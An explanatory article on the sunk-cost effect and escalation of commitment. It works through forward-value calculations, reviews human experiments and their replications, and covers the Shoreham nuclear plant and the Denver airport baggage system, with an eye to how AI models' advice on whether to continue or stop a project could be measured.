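# Sunk costs and escalation of commitment in advice from AI models

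## Sunk costs and the decision to continue or stop

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover. In standard economics, it should have no weight in the choice of what to do next, because it is gone whichever option one picks. People often give it weight anyway, for example by staying to the end of a bad film because they paid for the seat. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) opens with a remark Senator Denton made in 1981, when the US Congress was reviewing funds for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. He said that ending a project with $1.1 billion already in it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars".

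People now ask AI models the same sort of question, such as whether to finish a software system or go ahead with a launch after two years of work. The models learned from human writing, which reflects the habit of counting sunk costs, so their advice might repeat that habit, exaggerate it or correct it.

Arkes and Blumer defined the sunk-cost effect as "a greater tendency to continue an endeavor" after an investment in it. To show the effect, a test must also find that people are more willing to continue when somebody mentions the past spending, while future costs and benefits stay equal. Otherwise, almost any decision to continue after an investment would count. For example, a builder who has spent a lot on a house that lacks only its roof has a good reason to finish it regardless of the past spending, because adding the roof would complete the house.

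Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. De-escalation means reducing or ending the commitment. Both terms describe behavior, whatever its cause. A director may keep funding a failing product because of what it has already cost, because her bonus depends on it, or because she thinks the poor sales are temporary. A sunk-cost effect can also occur without escalation, when nothing is failing. For example, someone with tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend may go on the less enjoyable one because it cost more.

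### Forward value

The decision to continue or stop should depend on forward value, which is the expected future benefit of continuing minus both its future cost and what stopping now would bring. Continuing is the better choice only when forward value is positive.

For example, an owner has spent $90m on a project that would cost another $10m to finish, and the finished product would return $6m. Stopping now would recover $1m, perhaps from selling equipment. Continuing would lose $4m ($6m − $10m) and stopping would gain $1m, so the owner should stop. If the finished product would return $15m instead, continuing would gain $5m, which is more than the $1m from stopping, so the owner should finish.

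| | Finishing returns $6m | Finishing returns $15m |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, from today | −$4m | +$5m |
| Stop, from today | +$1m | +$1m |
| Forward value | −$5m | +$4m |
| Whole project, if finished | −$94m | −$85m |
| Whole project, if stopped | −$89m | −$89m |

The whole-project figures mislead people. Starting a project that ends $85m down was a mistake, but finishing it still leaves the owner $4m better off than stopping. The overall loss is as poor a reason to stop as the $90m already spent is to continue.

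Suppose an owner has already spent *K* on a project. Finishing it would cost a further *C* and return *B*, while stopping would bring in *S*. Over the life of the project, finishing leaves the owner with *B* − *C* − *K*, and stopping leaves *S* − *K*. The difference is *B* − *C* − *S*, which does not depend on *K*, whether *K* is $9m or $900m.

Governments have written this rule into their appraisal manuals. In Britain, *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, bars officials from counting sunk costs but asks them to consider what else they could do with resources they have already paid for, such as selling them. The $1m in the example falls under the second instruction. If the equipment came out of the $90m, only $89m is strictly sunk. In the United States, OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), from the White House budget office, also told federal agencies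 to ignore sunk costs, and said past experience matters "only in helping to estimate" future benefits and costs.

### When past spending properly counts

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that in many situations it is rational to let past spending affect a choice, because the spending carries information, reputations are at stake, or money and time are limited.

Past spending can also provide information that changes whether continuing is worthwhile. Suppose a prize worth $5m lies in one of ten sealed boxes, and opening a box costs $1m. Finding the prize takes five and a half boxes on average and costs $5.5m, so nobody should begin the search. But someone who has already opened five boxes without finding the prize should continue, because the expected cost of finding it is now only $3m. Each empty box raises the value of continuing in this example, but failures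 can also lower it, as when a company has drilled ten dry wells and has mostly learned that the field is poor.

McAfee and colleagues, quoted in the essayist Gwern's *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, argue that past spending is irrelevant to a rational firm only if the hazard is exactly constant, as with rolls of a die. The hazard is the chance that the next unit of investment brings success, given that none has come so far. They add that a large loss can be a sign of high variance, and high variance can make it more valuable to keep an option open.

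The box example shows a limit to this argument. The forward value would be the same $2m if a stranger had opened the five boxes for free, because it depends on those boxes being empty. Spending is a proxy for a fact about the future, so anyone who already knows that fact can ignore the spending.

Uncertainty is another reason to invest in a project that looks unprofitable. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives an example in which the first phase of a project costs $1. There is an even chance that this completes the project or that it needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project pays $2.8. The expected cost is $3, so committing to finish it would lose $0.2 on average. But the owner can pay for the first phase and walk away if the second proves necessary. With that option the project is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = $0.4, so the owner should begin. If the second phase does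 prove necessary, the owner should stop, because finishing would cost $4 and bring in only $2.8.

Waiting can also have value. Pindyck gives the example of a project that costs $3 today and pays $3.2. Next period the cost will either fall to $2 or rise to $4, with equal probability, and there is no interest. Building today earns $0.2. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, earns 0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = $0.6. The owner should therefore be willing to pay up to $0.4 to keep the project on hold for a period instead of building at once. An outsider might easily mistake those payments for sunk-cost reasoning.

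Uncertainty about engineering difficulties favours starting, because the owner can learn about them only by spending money on the work. But prices of labour and materials change whether or not anyone builds, so uncertainty about them favours waiting. In both cases Pindyck's rule is to invest as long as the expected cost to complete stays below a critical number, and past spending is not part of the rule.

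The same calculation can include reputation. If abandoning the project that returns $6m would lose the firm $6m in business from clients who no longer trust it to finish things, stopping now yields $1m − $6m = −$5m. That is worse than the −$4m from continuing, so the firm should finish. The calculation should count only damage to the firm's reputation. A manager who would look foolish for stopping has a private reason to continue that the firm does not share.

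Limits of money and time are easier to overlook. A firm that has spent most of its budget may be unable to afford the alternative it should have chosen at the start. Memory is also limited. In *Mnemonomics* (2011), Baliga and Ely propose that a person who has forgotten why a project looked good can treat the size of the past investment as a record of what they once knew, and they report an experiment that "lends some support" to the theory. According to a summary by the business school IESE, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie argue that when people have no settled preference between two options, sticking with the one they picked at least keeps them consistent. That argument does not help with the $90m project, because its options have stated prices.

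### Whether the effect is a fallacy

Gwern argues that many supposed sunk-cost errors are not errors, and that there is little evidence that the rest harm individuals. The main argument is about learning. Someone who is too hopeful about every new idea and always moves to whatever looks best today never commits a sunk-cost error. But they also never finish anything, because a new idea always looks better than a half-done one, so they never learn what any of the ideas were worth. A bias towards finishing would help this person.

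Gwern cites research that compared people's answers to sunk-cost questions with an index of 34 bad decisions and outcomes, such as bouncing a cheque or filing for bankruptcy. The correlation was 0.13 after controlling for decision-making style. The true relationship could be stronger, because the reliability of the measures was, according to Gwern, "almost uselessly low", and unreliable measures are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

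Gwern accepts that large organisations probably do have a problem with sunk costs, but attributes it more to politics than to psychology. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner that gave the "Concorde fallacy" its name, was a bad investment for the two governments, but it benefited the coalitions of politicians and officials who kept it going.

Experimenters can test for the sunk cost fallacy by removing the good reasons to continue and seeing whether past investment still has an effect. Animal parents often defend older young more fiercely, which could be because they have already invested more in them or because older young need less care from now on. In 1991 Maestripieri and Alleva separated these explanations in mice, in a study Gwern recounts by way of a later review. Some mothers nursed eight pups for eight days and others nursed four. A few hours before letting in a male intruder,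 the experimenters took four pups away from some of the large litters. Mothers with eight pups present defended them hardest. Among mothers with four pups present, it made no difference whether they had been raising four or eight, so the mice did not commit the fallacy.

People may be more willing to continue a project because they have already spent money on it. Arkes and Blumer gave students pairs of stories that were as similar as they could make them, except that in one story some of the money had already been spent. Far more students chose to spend the rest in that version. Arkes and Blumer conceded that with stories this complex it is "virtually impossible to rule out every alternate explanation".

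Later studies have addressed some of these gaps and have tended to find a small effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, object that in older field studies a higher price could have signalled better quality. In their online experiment, 1,806 people bought a ticket to a paid counting task. Buyers knew the possible prices beforehand and learned only afterwards which one they had to pay, so they could not infer anything about the task from the price. An extra $2 of sunk cost increased the time they spent on the task by 1.1 minutes, compared with an average of about 14 minutes. The effect was 0.09 of a standard deviation, just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.054). Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk-cost bias when people decided whether to put more money into a project.

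Guenzel, a finance researcher at Wharton, studied company takeovers in which the final cost to the buyer rose or fell more or less at random. Higher costs made buyers 8 to 9% less likely to sell the business later. These chance changes should have little bearing on whether a business is worth keeping, so it is hard to explain the result as buyers learning something useful from the cost.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a habit can be useful overall and still give the wrong answer in a particular case. Arkes himself, writing with Peter Ayton in 1999, attributed the effect to adults over-applying the sound rule "don't waste". A choice is an error if past spending still influences it when the future value of continuing is known. If that value is uncertain, calling the choice a "fallacy" means guessing what the person had in mind, so the neutral term "sunk-cost effect"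 is safer.

### Models that decide and models that advise

A language model is a program that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, and then train further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the question, any attached documents and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "continue" on one run and "stop" on the next. Researchers therefore use repeated sampling, which means submitting the same prompt many times and counting the answers. If the answer is "continue" in 62 of 100 runs without any mention of past spending and in 75 of 100 runs with it, the estimated effect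 of the mention is 13 percentage points. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model generates an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

When a model answers a question about a $90m project, someone else has spent the money, and the prompt only describes it. This prior-investment framing states how much someone has already spent, and on what, without changing the forward value. A researcher can add or remove it freely. An agent's position is a little different because the failed attempts in its prompt may be its own.

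The right measure depends on who makes the final choice. When the model decides, as when an agent either keeps working on a broken program or gives up, researchers should count its choices. When the model advises, they should examine its recommendation, which may come with conditions and often goes to someone whose hopes are plain from the question. To measure how advice affects the person who decides after reading it, they have to compare people who received advice with people who did not.

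Results for one of these arrangements may not hold for another. A model that reliably chooses to stop when the decision is its own might still advise an anxious founder to continue. Or it might recommend stopping every time but have no effect because people ignore its advice.

Unaided people are the baseline for judging whether a model does better or worse. Suppose mentioning past spending raises the share of unaided people who choose to continue by 20 percentage points. If it raises the share of the model's answers that favor continuing by about as much, the model inherits the bias. The model amplifies the bias if that share rises by 35 points, or if the increase among people it advises is clearly larger than 20 points.

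## Experiments with people

Unaided people favour continuing more strongly in some experiments than in others. In 1976 Barry Staw, a researcher on organisations, gave students a failing investment and varied whether they had chosen it themselves. In 1985 Arkes and Blumer varied whether anyone had already invested. Researchers have since used both designs to test language models, and those tests share the designs' weaknesses.

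### Staw's investment task

In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), about 240 business students read a case about a company with falling profits. The company had an extra $10m for research and development, all of which had to go to either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Five years later it had another $20m, which the student, as a senior executive, could split between the two divisions in any proportion. Half the students read that the division given the first $10m had returned to profit while the other had declined further, and half read the opposite.

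Staw varied responsibility as well as this difference in outcome, which made four groups. Some students chose which division got the first $10m after looking at ten years of sales and earnings for both. They explained their choice briefly and wrote their names on every page. Others read that a different executive had already made the first choice, and they decided only how to split the $20m.

Students gave a failing division the most money when they had chosen it themselves. Those students put 64.8% of the $20m (about $13m) back into the division after it failed, but only 46.0% (about $9.2m) after it succeeded. These figures come from *Escalation Bias* by Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), who obtained the case materials from Staw. Students who had inherited the first choice also put more into the division after failure than after success, but the difference was smaller.

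Staw's explanation was self-justification. A person who feels responsible for a bad result puts in more money so that the original decision can still turn out well. Someone who inherits the decision has less need to justify it.

The task has no correct answer, however. In the version that Armstrong and colleagues ran, the failing division's annual loss grew from $1.12m to $4.16m over five years while the other division became profitable. Students could not work out from those figures what the next $10m would earn in either division. They might reasonably back the profitable division, rescue the weak one or split the money to spread the risk. The experiment can therefore show that responsibility changes people's choices without showing that any of those choices was wrong.

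The responsible students may also have thought more highly of their division. They had picked the one that looked better to them, whereas many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed in 2009 that such preferences explain the apparent effect of responsibility. If they are right, an adviser who would have backed the failing project from the start may want to continue it even though someone else made the decision.

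### Attempts to repeat it

In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986), Ming and Alan Singer ran only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, where people were responsible and the division had failed. They observed no escalation. Their 96 participants put an average of 46% of the money back into the division, according to Armstrong and colleagues, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment.

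Armstrong and colleagues then moved the case from research to marketing. The 365 students in their study made decisions about advertising or product design, and all of them had made the first choice themselves. Some saw five years of results and others saw five quarters, to test whether people kept investing because they thought it was too early to judge.

Share of the $20m that people put back into the division they had chosen:

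| Experiment | Results shown | After failure | After success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw, research | Yearly | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, advertising, MBA students | Yearly | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Same, undergraduates | Yearly | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Same, undergraduates | Quarterly | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Same, New Zealand undergraduates | Yearly | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Same, New Zealand undergraduates | Quarterly | 58.1% | 54.2% |
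| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Yearly | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Same | Quarterly | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Across the seven comparisons, people reinvested an average of 54.1% after failure and 55.2% after success. They invested more after failure in only two of the seven, and neither difference was statistically significant. Because everyone was responsible for the first choice, these experiments cannot show whether responsibility matters. But they suggest that failure doesn't generally make people invest more in a choice they were responsible for.

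In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) ran all four of Staw's groups, using a Polish translation of his case and a final sample of 365 participants, about 1.5 times as many as Staw had. People put more money into the division that was doing well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they invested (p = 0.83) or on how they reacted to failure (p = 0.70). Both effects were close to zero, in a sample that had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

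This is strong evidence against a large effect of responsibility in the written task, but the replication didn't ask participants to explain their first choice. Staw required this of the students who were responsible for that choice, and it may have committed them to it. Białek and colleagues dropped the step because they thought it would also improve memory for the material, making it hard to isolate the effect of responsibility.

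Other attempts have reproduced part of the effect. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found "partial support" for Staw's result. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the task under the usual rules of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when the news came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves.

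Staw's result is therefore an unreliable baseline. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave his task to a language model and compared the model with the 1976 students. A model that moves money away from the failing division differs from those students but behaves much like the participants in the study by Białek and colleagues.

### Theatre tickets and the radar-blank plane

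Arkes and Blumer tested whether people use something more when they have paid more for it. They enrolled the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre. After each customer asked for a ticket, the seller charged $15, $13 or $8, in random order, and explained any discount as a promotion. All the customers had decided to buy before they learned the price, so those who paid more were no keener on theatre than the others. Arkes and Blumer dropped six people who had come as couples, because partners would decide together whether to go. They then counted the colour-coded ticket stubs after each play.

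| Price paid | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than those with a discount. In the second half the groups did not differ significantly.

This evidence is thin, because each group had only 17 to 19 people and the analysis of the whole season found no significant effect of price. Arkes and Blumer found the difference by comparing pairs of groups within the first half, using one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would have given p-values of about 0.08. The size of the discount also made no difference, since the people who saved $7 went about as often as those who saved $2.

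The theatre customers were deciding whether to use something they already owned. Arkes and Blumer used a vignette to study decisions about spending more on a project. Students imagined being president of an airline company that had invested $10m in a plane that conventional radar cannot detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing their own plane. Other students read that an employee had suggested spending the last $1m of research funds on developing such a plane, when the competitor's plane was already on the market. Of these 60 students, 10 (17%) agreed to the spending.

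The gap of 69 percentage points is enormous, and the story is easy to adapt, which makes it a tempting baseline for a model.

Arkes and Blumer considered their question about two ski trips a purer test. In the original version, 33 of 61 students chose a $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. In a later version, a radio station gave the trips away, so nobody had paid, yet 44 of 86 students still chose the one worth $100. Arkes and Blumer found no significant difference between the two versions and drew no firm conclusion about whether having their own money at stake affects people's choices. Students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, even though the story said they would enjoy the cheaper one more. If so, the original answers are poor evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

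### Money spent and nearness to completion

A more serious problem with the radar-blank vignette is that only the version with past spending describes the plane as 90% complete. The students who voted to finish it may have been reacting to the $10m, how close the plane was to completion, or both.

Arkes and Blumer addressed a related objection, that students might have expected the plane in the new project to be inferior because it would cost $1m in total rather than $10m. They therefore raised the cost of the new project to $10m, and again 10 of 60 students agreed to it. But one group was then deciding whether to spend $1m and the other whether to spend $10m. Neither comparison offered both groups the same plane for the same further cost, which would have required a version in which the company was given a plane that was already nine-tenths built.

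In 1990, the management researcher Howard Garland tested how the sunk cost effect grows with the amount spent. He used the radar-blank story and varied how much of the budget was already gone. People became steadily more willing to authorise more money as the share spent rose. But the project was also closer to completion when more had been spent, so either sunk costs or nearness to completion could explain the results.

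In 1993, Donald Conlon and Garland varied the amount spent on a project independently of how complete it was, so a project could have used most of its money and still be far from finished. People were much more willing to continue when the project was nearly complete, and the amount spent had little effect of its own.

Being close to completion is often a good reason to continue, as with the house that lacks only its roof. It becomes a bias when the remaining costs and benefits are equal and people still prefer the project that is further along. Answers to the original radar-blank questions, whether from people or a model, could reflect good reasoning about the remaining cost, a liking for finishing things, or a sunk-cost effect, and the answers alone don't show which. A model might recommend finishing the plane because it infers that a nearly complete project is cheap to finish, and not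 because of the $10m.

### Why people continue

Loss framing is another explanation for escalation, besides self-justification and a wish to finish. It rests on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. For someone already deep in loss, losing a bit more therefore matters much less than winning the money back.

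Arkes and Blumer use an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which two friends have tickets to a football game and a blizzard begins. One friend got his ticket free and the other paid. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in dollars, travelling through the blizzard is as unpleasant as losing $16, and the game brings 4 units of pleasure. The friend with the free ticket gains 4 from the game and suffers √16 = 4 from the blizzard, so he does not care whether he goes.

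The other friend paid $9. If he stays at home, he feels the loss of the ticket as √9 = 3 units of pain. If he goes, he combines the ticket and the blizzard into one loss of $25, which he feels as 5 units, and he gains 4 from the game. Going leaves him at −1 and staying at −3, so he goes. This result depends on his combining the two losses. If he treated the $9 as gone in both cases, he would be indifferent, like his friend.

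Jessup, Assaad and Wick (2018), in *Why choose wisely if you have already paid?*, tested how payment affects choice with a three-coloured roulette wheel. One colour covered 40% of the wheel and the others 30% each. Every colour paid the same prize, so players should always have picked the largest. In the first study, people who played for free picked it 82% of the time, compared with 64% for people who paid €0.50 a spin. However, only nine people played for free, and the prizes differed between the groups. A second study with 77 people equalised the average winnings, and again those who paid made significantly more bad choices.

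Prospect theory can explain this if payment shifts the reference point. Someone who has paid to play would then see every result except a win as a loss, and the differences between the options would feel smaller. Jessup and colleagues found that, of the models they compared, only those with such a shift could reproduce the pattern. But their players never had the option to stop, so the experiment is better evidence for loss framing in general than for why people continue projects.

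Arkes and Blumer instead preferred the explanation that people do not want to seem wasteful. They asked students to imagine two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5. Both are now cooked, a guest has cancelled, and one dinner must be thrown away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. The amount of food wasted is the same either way. There is also no failing project to rescue or decision to defend, so self-justification and a wish to finish can't easily explain why most of those with a preference chose the $5 dinner.

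The wish to avoid waste can also lead people to turn down a better replacement for something they recently bought. In another vignette, a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. When the company had recently spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students (77%) would buy the press. When it had spent the money on a new press of its own, only 43 of 81 (53%) would. In both versions, the competitor's press was 50% faster than the company's current one and cost half as much to run. Some of those who refused pointed out that they already had a good new press.

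Arkes published further studies of waste in 1996. A later registered report, *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, repeated three of them and reproduced the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. People do not always know why they chose something, so these ratings are weaker evidence than the choices themselves.

Past spending may also affect what people believe about a project's prospects. Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the chance that the radar-blank plane would be a financial success. The average estimate was 41% when the company had already invested and 34% when it had not. The spending may have made participants more optimistic, but they might also reasonably have given a nearly finished plane better odds than an idea. An adviser can apply the rule about sunk costs correctly and still recommend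 continuing because the forecast is too high.

### How large the effect is

Estimates of the sunk cost effect vary with the kind of test. The 69-point gap for the radar-blank plane may be partly due to the project being nearly complete. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found an effect of only 0.09 of a standard deviation in their online ticket experiment.

Sleesman and colleagues combined many published studies of escalation in a 2012 meta-analysis. A pooled average can be too high if researchers seldom publish null results. The record of replications is also incomplete. In FORRT's online atlas of replications, the entry for *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists only two, one failed and one mixed, both from 2021 or later, and omits the failures from the 1980s and 1990s.

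People may also choose differently when their decisions have real consequences than when they respond to hypothetical scenarios. Negrini and colleagues tested both in one sample. According to Białek and colleagues, the participants showed a sunk-cost effect in the traditional hypothetical scenarios and the reverse effect when they made actual investment decisions. Because the same people did both, the result is a reason for caution about hypothetical scenarios in particular. A model might likewise show a large effect in a hypothetical scenario and none when it controls a budget.

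Some tests with real choices do find a sunk cost effect. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), people worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for an unambiguously better one. About 23% kept the worse lottery. Ronayne and colleagues attribute about one third of this to the endowment effect, which means valuing something more because one owns it. The rest, still a substantial minority of participants, seem to have kept the lottery because they had worked for it.

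Results for time and effort are mixed. In 2001 the marketing researcher Dilip Soman found that the sunk cost effect is weaker for time than for money, as Petrov, Chan and colleagues recount in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023). Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe a series of direct replications that failed to reproduce an earlier effect of mental effort. Researchers shouldn't assume that the same baseline applies to a founder who asks about two years of work and one who has spent $2m.

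It is also unclear whether knowledge or careful thinking protects people. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had already covered sunk costs in class, and the students' own professor handed out the questionnaires. About a third chose the more expensive trip, the same proportion as among psychology students who had never studied economics. However, the ski-trip question is a doubtful measure. Ronayne and colleagues found that people's capacity for cognitive reflection (checking an intuitive answer before accepting it) helped explain who kept the worse lottery. Białek and colleagues found no link between reflection and escalation, but they observed almost no escalation.

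### When someone else spent the money

An adviser usually has not made the investment. Advisers should therefore be less prone to escalation if people persist with a failing investment mainly to justify their own decision to make it, but they could be just as prone if people persist to avoid waste, because the money is wasted whoever spent it.

Arkes and Blumer put readers close to an adviser's position by rewriting the radar-blank vignette about "Acme Airlines" so that the reader was no longer the president and only judged what the company should do.

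| Version | Invest, with past spending | Invest, without past spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader is the president | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 69 points |
| Reader judges Acme | 37 of 58 (64%) | 2 of 35 + 2 (5%) | 58 points |

In the Acme version without past spending, 2 students said yes and 35 said no, which makes 2 of 37.

Arkes and Blumer compared only the two groups that read about past spending. Presidents were more willing than outsiders to continue, but taking this together with the ski-trip result, Arkes and Blumer saw only "equivocal support" for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the effect. Outsiders were also less keen on the project when nothing had been spent. Past spending made a difference of 69 points for presidents and 58 for outsiders, and with groups this small, that gap could easily be chance. In both versions, the project with past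 spending was also nearer to completion, so the effect of spending can't be isolated.

Christopher Olivola's *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018) examined how people respond to sunk costs incurred by someone else. In one scenario, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into it. The effect did not depend on how close they were to that person or whether the person would find out. A general dislike of waste fits these results better than self-justification or politeness. The people deciding had no investment of their own to justify, and politeness should matter more with a friend or when the other person is watching.

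Managers who take over a project from someone else are in a similar position. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the common advice to put a new manager in charge of a troubled project. They worked with the management of an engineering firm to write a case, and gave it to 123 of the firm's employees who had managerial experience. In the case, the firm had authorised $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 when the client began to favour a competitor. Half the employees read that they had authorised the money themselves, and the other half read that their predecessor had.

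In a study by Barton and colleagues, employees could stop or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000. Unlike in Staw's task, the expected value of continuing can be calculated. The expected recovery is $20,000, so continuing loses $20,000 on average. The study found "conditional support" for having different people make the first decision and the next one. The researchers also told half the employees that the original decision had shown good judgment and told the other half that it had shown poor judgment. They expected reassurance to reduce escalation, but it did not, which counts against the idea that people continue because they feel their competence is in doubt.

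Responsibility may still increase escalation without being necessary for it. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation, but escalation could occur without them. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt re-examined in 2022 whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT records their results as mixed. A company that brings in an outsider therefore cannot count on an unbiased opinion.

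In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who escalated after an investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. The ratings reversed when there had been no earlier investment. The pattern held when real money was at stake. A manager who continues for the sake of reputation may therefore be right about how others will judge the decision, and an adviser who recommends stopping may have to persuade people who think less of those who stop.

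## Case studies and surveys of failing projects

Participants in these experiments mostly decided alone, within minutes, after reading a page or two of facts. Large projects run for years, and the people who could stop them answer to boards, voters, lenders and contractors. Ross and Staw (1993) pointed out in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* that almost all research on escalation concerned individuals, and they studied a power company instead.

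In 1987 the same two researchers sorted the causes of escalation into four groups. Project causes are economic, such as a large expected payoff or a high cost of closing the project down. Psychological causes include optimism and the wish to justify an earlier decision. Social causes come from other people, as when a manager has backed a project in public and would lose face by dropping it. Organisational causes include internal politics, and jobs and budgets that depend on the project.

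Ross and Staw also expected the mix of causes to change over time. In their model, economics matters most at the start, psychological and social causes grow once results disappoint, and organisational causes can keep a project going after the economic case for it has collapsed. They reported that the power company's history supported the model.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private utility near New York City, proposed a nuclear plant at Shoreham in the mid-1960s. The New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* (1996) traces how the estimates grew:

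| Year | Planned size | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | – | $65m–$75m | – |
| 1967 | 540 megawatts | $124m | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 megawatts | $217m | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 megawatts | $560m | 1977 |
| Final | 820 megawatts | $5.6bn | Major construction finished in 1983 |

Construction began only in 1973, when the estimate was already more than seven times the original. Most of the money was still unspent, so sunk costs are a poor explanation for why LILCO went ahead. The company expected demand for electricity to keep growing, and it had chosen a bigger reactor partly for economies of scale.

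LILCO attributed most of the later increase to stricter federal safety rules, which also forced design changes at other nuclear plants. Delay added to the cost too, because the company was borrowing to build, and interest made up $2bn of the final total.

In 1983 the backup diesel generators failed a test, and Suffolk County, where the plant stood, withdrew from evacuation planning, but LILCO carried on. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, allowed LILCO to run the reactor at up to 5% of capacity, and it did so that August. LILCO's managers thought that they would probably get a full licence and that waiting would only add to the cost. But even the low-power test contaminated the plant with radioactivity, making it harder to dispose of. This lowered the value of stopping and so made continuing look better.

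The state's utility regulator decided in December 1985 that management errors had caused $1.4bn of the cost, and it made shareholders bear that part. Customers were to pay the other $4.2bn over 40 years. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 heightened public fears, the state legislature created a public authority to close Shoreham and gave it the power to take over LILCO. The company's board rejected three offers from the authority in 1988.

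The company finally gave up the plant in a 1989 settlement with Governor Mario Cuomo. It promised never to run Shoreham as a nuclear plant, and in return the state agreed to restore the company's finances, partly through higher electricity rates. Shoreham never supplied commercial power. Decommissioning, closure and property costs came to another $965m.

All four groups of causes are plausible here, though some are easier to document than others. The project causes were that the plant was finished by 1985 and would be costly to close. The managers' confidence about the licence may have been a psychological cause, or just a reasonable forecast. Their public fight with the county was a social cause, since it made it harder to back down. The organisational cause is the clearest, because LILCO owned the whole plant and had put so much into it that abandoning it without help would have threatened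 the company.

The settlement ended the project by changing the consequences of stopping for LILCO, and the managers did not have to decide that they had been wrong about the plant.

### Denver's baggage system

Denver began building a new airport in late 1989 and planned to open it in autumn 1993. *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) follows the airport's automated baggage system from its adoption to its partial abandonment. Montealegre and Keil also described the baggage system for managers in *Cutting Your Losses*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review.

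The original plan left baggage handling to the airlines, and in 1991 United Airlines hired BAE Automated Systems to automate its own concourse. With construction well under way, the city then decided that it wanted one system for the whole airport. In April 1992 it gave BAE a $175.6m contract for a network of 3,100 computer-controlled carts that would serve 20 airlines and move more than 1,000 bags a minute. The airport was due to open 18 months later.

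Construction problems and then the baggage system delayed the opening. In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags, and they saw piles of clothes under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely. At first he said the airport would not open until he had seen the system work. The city had no backup if the system failed, as Westword's *Crash and Carry* had warned.

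The delay at Denver airport was costing $1m a day. The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005) puts the cost of building the baggage system at $186m, about as much as six months of delay. Calleam Consulting's *Denver Airport Baggage Handling System Case Study* reports that in August 1994 an outside consultancy, Logplan, recommended a manual system of tugs and trolleys, which the city built.

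United objected because it had put a lot of work into automating its concourse. After negotiations, United kept a simplified version of the automated system there, and the rest of the airport used the manual system. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and close to $2bn over budget.

Montealegre and Keil divided the process of de-escalation into four phases:

1. Managers recognise that there is a problem. In Denver this took a public failure and pressure from outside.
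2. They re-examine the course they have chosen. Webb's question changed from how to make the baggage system work to how to open the airport.
3. They look for an alternative and make it acceptable to others. The consultants' report gave the manual system some authority.
4. They carry out an exit. The city blamed BAE for the failure and called the manual system a temporary "backup", so nobody had to announce that the original decision was a mistake.

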